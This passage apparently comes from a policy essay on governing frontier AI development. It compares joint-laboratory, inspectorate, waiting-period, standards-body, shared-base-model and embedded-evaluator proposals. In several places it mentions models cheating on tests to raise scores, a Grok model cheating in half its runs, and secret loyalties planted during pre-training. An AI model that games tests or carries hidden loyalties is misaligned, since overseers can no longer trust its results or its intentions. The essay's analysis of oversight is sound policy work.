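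The terms most likely to attract America would also weaken the project's checks on it. If America held 52% of the votes, it could join without giving up much, but its partners would gain little power to restrain it. Even so, they would probably have more influence than if America built AGI alone.

In 1946 America proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. America would have given up its bombs only after the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first, and the plan failed. Brundage admits that his own proposal is a lot like the Baruch Plan. He sees some hope because private companies developed AI, whereas a military project developed the bomb. But the companies have their own reasons to resist a merger.

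Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is an exception, at least in principle. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes his remarks at Davos that January. Asked whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed, he said, "I think so." He said he had always hoped that as AGI approached, the world's best minds would collaborate in an international equivalent of CERN and take "the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", with philosophers, economists and social scientists also taking part. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be useless unless the rest of the world accepted some minimum standards.

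The journalist Robert Wright observed that this is easy to say when nobody expects the others to agree. Waiting for the final steps would keep several developers competing until then, but the leader would have to give up its advantage just when it was most valuable. Somebody would also have to decide when the final steps had begun, and the developers themselves would be best placed to judge that.

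### Inspectors instead of a joint laboratory

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the versions of the idea that governments might accept would do little for safety, and the versions that would help are unrealistic. It says the main obstacle is a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research would not fix. It therefore recommends that governments agree on "red lines", things that no developer may do, and then create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check compliance. The IAEA sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites but leaves countries to run their own reactors.

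The leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all called for international oversight, and Hassabis and Sam Altman have mentioned an equivalent of the IAEA. They have an obvious reason to prefer inspections to a merger, because inspections would let them keep their companies. But their support makes inspections easier to achieve, and inspectors would still have several developers to compare.

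Belfield explains how an agency might look for secret training runs. Auditors could send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. If such a run occupied 2% of the registered chips and auditors tested 100 at random, they would have an 87% chance of picking at least one chip used in the run. Auditors would not need to see what any customer was computing. Countries that refused inspections could lose the right to import advanced chips. Many of the steps in making these chips can each be done by only one to three companies, whereas each item that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

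This method cannot find chips that are missing from the register. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Even if inspectors found every chip, they would not know whether a model was aligned, so they could enforce a limit on training much more confidently than a rule against building dangerous AI.

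Governments could have both an inspectorate and a joint laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single training facility whose models would be released to users under an agency's supervision. Belfield's agency would do the same for the allied partnership. Governments could create the inspectorate first and would still benefit from it even if they never agreed on a laboratory.

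### Several public laboratories

In his 2023 essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, proposed another alternative to a single project. He wanted a network of non-profit, publicly funded laboratories overseen by several countries. The laboratories would study how to make AI safe and how to defend against dangerous AI. He wanted several because one could fail or fall into the wrong hands. If its leaders misused their AI, the other laboratories could use their own systems to resist.

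A project with several laboratories would keep much of the benefit an overseer gets from having rival developers. Officials could compare the laboratories' results, and an employee who objected to one laboratory's decisions could move to another.

The laboratories could still race if their governments did, and each additional laboratory would be another place where an accident or theft could happen. Several frontier laboratories would cost far more than one unless they shared data centres, which would expose them to the same failures. The network would not replace private companies, so unless governments also restrained those companies, it would either add competitors to the race or fall behind and have no frontier models of its own to study. The laboratories would also have to be willing to criticise one another in public, which might be difficult if the same governments funded them all.

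## Can the benefits of several developers be kept without the race?

Bengio's network would add public laboratories to the private ones. Other proposals keep the existing companies and try to make their competition less dangerous. Some would limit every company's pace or set up a safety body for them to share. Others would divide the work of building AI differently or rely on outside evaluators instead of rivals.

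### A waiting period for new models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a federal law that would apply to every frontier developer. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and assessors would work inside each company. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

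The newest part of Amodei's plan is a waiting period. Developers use each new model to help build the next, so each advance can speed up the one after it. Under the plan, nobody could use a much stronger model for that purpose for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. A company that finished such a model on 1 March could still sell it if it passed its tests, but the company's researchers would have to keep using the previous model to develop new ones until at least 30 April.

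Because every company has to wait, none falls behind by being careful. The companies stay separate, so an overseer can still compare them and employees can still move between them.

The wait would not slow development much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates the effect of a wait that begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are central estimates within very wide ranges. The effect is small partly because research would continue with the older models.

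Even the longer delay is shorter than the seven-month average gap that Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models, so America could probably wait that long and stay ahead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would need a deal with China. In the meantime, the AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

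Companies could also avoid the waiting period. It would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making ten improvements of 5% each, which compound to 63%. The waiting period also depends on the embedded assessors, because somebody inside each company would have to check which models its researchers were using.

### What Anthropic has tried by itself

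Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait. It also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve its alignment work, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Both could be right, since a company can lose much of its lead through a delay without the field slowing down.

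The delay is better evidence of restraint than the September appeals, because Anthropic gave something up in a close race and no incident had forced it to. If a rival now accepted a similar delay, that would be better evidence of a race to the top.

Amodei describes one way good practices spread between developers. When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail", those companies become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them this. A single project would not have to compete for staff in this way, but several developers under a common speed limit still would.

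Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, which encourages others to run both races. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. A legal limit would ease this problem because a company could stay near the front without having to go faster.

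### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Limits on pace | Status |
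|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | None | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before a model's release | None | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, for internal use as well as release | The regulator can require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |

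The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's plan. The regulator could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A single agency with evaluators inside every company could compare the companies' internal practices directly, which no public index can do.

Whether the government should do the testing itself depends partly on how many developers there are. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that with roughly five developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. But it warns that a requirement to pass an assessment is effective only if the testing agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

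Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after signing, or in July 2028 if it were signed in January 2027. But the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

It is uncertain whether the FRONTIER Act will pass. According to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original version in July, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised one. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both houses, but to enact a bill they will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

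### A standards body run by the developers

Until Congress acts, the companies are mostly regulating themselves. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord promising stronger internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December, company leaders and the government agreed that the companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The accord is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

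Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to found a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokers and is funded by them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed the idea in July, thought industry would have to provide most of the money for good staff and computing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

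FINRA can fine brokers or expel them. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. Nobody has yet explained how the new body would enforce its rules.

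The proposed standards body may also miss the companies that most need watching. Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). xAI, whose Grok 4.7 cheated in half of its runs in Gray Swan's tests, is not a founder. If the body did cover every developer, small companies might suspect that the founders had written the rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

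The body could still be useful, because an overseer could compare three companies much more easily if they all tested their models in the same way and published each result under the company's name. But the founders would be paying for the body that certified the auditors they hired, and government supervision would matter most there.

### The antitrust problem

America's Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can often agree on technical safety standards without breaking it, but agreeing to release better products more slowly looks like restricting supply. Such an agreement is hard to defend on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned engineers from competing on price and argued that such competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme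 Court rejected this defence because it treated competition itself as the danger.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers will need evidence of an actual agreement, because rivals are allowed to hold similar opinions and to lobby together for a law. But even a weak lawsuit could make company lawyers nervous about safety talks.

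Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let companies share test methods and incident reports, but it would be a weak basis for an agreement to delay new models. A law requiring a 60-day wait avoids the problem, because companies that wait are obeying the government rather than making a deal with their rivals.

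### Would developers who cooperate still expose each other?

Even legal cooperation could weaken one of the main benefits of having rivals, which is that they expose each other's flaws. Suppose a company could gain $10 million in business by publicising a competitor's flaw, but an unspoken understanding not to embarrass each other is worth $3 million a year to each. If they expect to work together for three years, silence is worth only $9 million, so the company gains more by speaking out. At four years, silence is worth $12 million and becomes the better choice. A permanent safety body gives the same few people a reason to stay on good terms for much longer than four years.

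FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had this kind of trouble. It regulated the dealers who traded shares on Nasdaq, which it also owned. Dealers then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, a 1994 paper by the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Traders in similar shares on other exchanges used every eighth. The SEC later found that the association had failed to police its members properly.

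Christie and Schultz were not Nasdaq dealers, and they could compare Nasdaq with other exchanges. Members of an AI standards body might also keep quiet about each other's failures. The body could reduce this danger by making incident reports compulsory, so that no member has to decide whether to embarrass another. It could also share its data with outside researchers and leave members free to test and criticise each other's models in public.

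### One base model, many companies

Another approach is to merge only part of the work. Tom Davidson suggests having one closely watched pre-training project that supplies many companies. The table shows how a model moves through this arrangement.

| Stage | Who does it | What an overseer could still compare |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the data and pre-training the base model | The project | Nothing, except earlier or foreign models |
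| Looking for flaws in the base model | The project, then each company | What different companies found in the same model |
| Training the model to follow instructions and act as an agent | Each company | How often the finished models cheat or help with misuse |
| Adding safeguards and monitoring customers' use | Each company | Resistance to attacks, and how quickly companies notice incidents |
| Designing and pricing products | Each company | Mostly cost and convenience |

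If one developer did all the pre-training and many companies adapted its models, much of the competition that customers notice would remain. Some whistleblowing would also continue because staff who adapt models would have many possible employers, though pre-training specialists would have only one.

Comparing the companies' products would become less informative in one respect, because every company would inherit the base model's flaws and subtracting the average score would hide them. Subtracting the average would also hide a secret loyalty planted during pre-training, which might reach every product at once.

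On the other hand, many more people could examine the base model. A company with a copy of the weights could study what happens inside the model, not just how it answers prompts. If ten companies each had an independent 30% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one found it would be 97%. The companies would also have a good reason to complain, because a faulty base model would make their products worse. They might complain less if the project could refuse them its next model.

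To limit the risk of theft, the project could keep the weights in its own data centres and let companies train their versions there. But outsiders would then probably have less freedom to examine the model's internals, and the project could watch what its customers were doing.

Sharing a base model would not necessarily stop the race either. When xAI launched Grok 4 in 2025, it said it had done reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". Companies with the same base model could still compete on this kind of training, which comes after pre-training and can teach a model to cheat for a better score. A limit on pre-training alone would miss a growing part of the training. To end the race, the government would have to limit the later training too, which would leave companies with less to compete on.

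### Making the leader sell its older weights

Forethought has also suggested making the leading developer sell older model weights to its rivals. The companies would stay separate, but none could get very far ahead. For example, if the leader had to sell any weights more than six months old, and buyers could use them at once, rivals that bought them would be at most about six months behind.

| Leader's lead before the sale | Best model available to its rivals afterwards | Remaining lead |
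|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Their own | 3 months |
| 6 months | Their own, or the leader's equally good older model | 6 months |
| 12 months | The leader's six-month-old model | 6 months |
| 24 months | The leader's six-month-old model | 6 months |

The rule takes effect only when one company pulls ahead, which is when exclusive access to the best AI becomes most dangerous. Overseers would still have several capable developers, and the leader's rivals would have models good enough to help search its newest system for a secret loyalty.

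The rule could make development safer or less safe. Companies would lose less by coming second, so they would have less reason to skip precautions. But a leader with a shorter lead has less time to be careful. In the race model with full information, halving the lead would leave the leader's safety level unchanged only if the rule also halved the enmity, which is how much a company loses when a rival wins.

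Six months might also be too long. If AI capabilities doubled every three months, a six-month-old model would be a quarter as capable as the leader's newest one. Weights sold to a careless buyer could leak, so the government would have to decide which companies were secure enough to receive them, and that would tend to exclude small companies.

An American antitrust case suggests what such a rule might achieve. In 1956 the government made the Bell telephone company license its existing patents without charge. Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that innovation increased for many years in other industries but not in telecommunications, where Bell could still shut out competitors. Old weights might likewise help many companies build products but do little for competition at the frontier if the leader also had most of the chips.

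### Outside evaluators in place of rivals

None of these arrangements works unless somebody can see inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

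OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November. It had reached agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

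Independent reviewers are already better at finding errors than rival developers are. METR and Redwood Research corrected OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face break-in, whereas OpenAI identified little in the 2025 cross-evaluation as new to it. Independent reviewers can also be given the same access as employees, which no company would give a competitor.

METR can also compare developers, because it works inside two of them. If Anthropic called a precaution impractical, METR might have seen OpenAI use it. Confidentiality could prevent METR from saying so publicly, but a law could let it tell a regulator. OpenAI also uses three other organisations, which makes it less likely that a gap in METR's methods will go unnoticed.

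Delays are more worrying than redactions. If a model goes on sale in 30 days and a critical report appears in 60, customers will have used the model for a month before they can read the warning. Evaluators cannot order a company to stop. They may be free to refuse a request to delay a report, but those that hope to be invited back have a reason to agree.

AI systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Amodei's waiting period would help a little by giving assessors two or three months to study a strong new model before it starts contributing to its successor.

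### Would evaluators stay independent with only one developer?

Evaluators could do much of the same work inside a single project, because they don't need a rival developer to read its records and test its models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the Pentagon stations its own staff inside weapons contractors' factories to oversee the work as it happens. But those inspectors represent a customer who wants weapons that work, whereas if the government built the AI, its inspectors would be checking their own employer.

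An outside evaluator that earns equal amounts from five developers loses a fifth of its income if one stops hiring it, but with a single project it would lose all of it. An evaluator funded by donations would still depend on the project for access to frontier models, and its staff would have nowhere else to practise their skills.

Even publicly employed examiners can grow too close to the companies they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised banks. He found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks, although they had several large ones to compare and were not paid by any of them.

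It would also be harder to tell whether a single project was abusing its power to redact, because there would be no other developer to compare it with. If there were several developers, and OpenAI removed 30 pages from METR's reports while Anthropic removed two, people would ask why.

A legislature could protect the evaluators by giving them a legal right of entry and several years' funding that the project could not cut. A committee with security clearances could read what the project had removed and settle disputes about delays. Two or more organisations could work separately, using different methods, and study foreign open-weight models to keep some basis for comparison. They would then have a good chance of noticing a missing precaution. But if the project's leaders replied that the precaution was impossible, the evaluators would have no other frontier developer in the country to point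 to.
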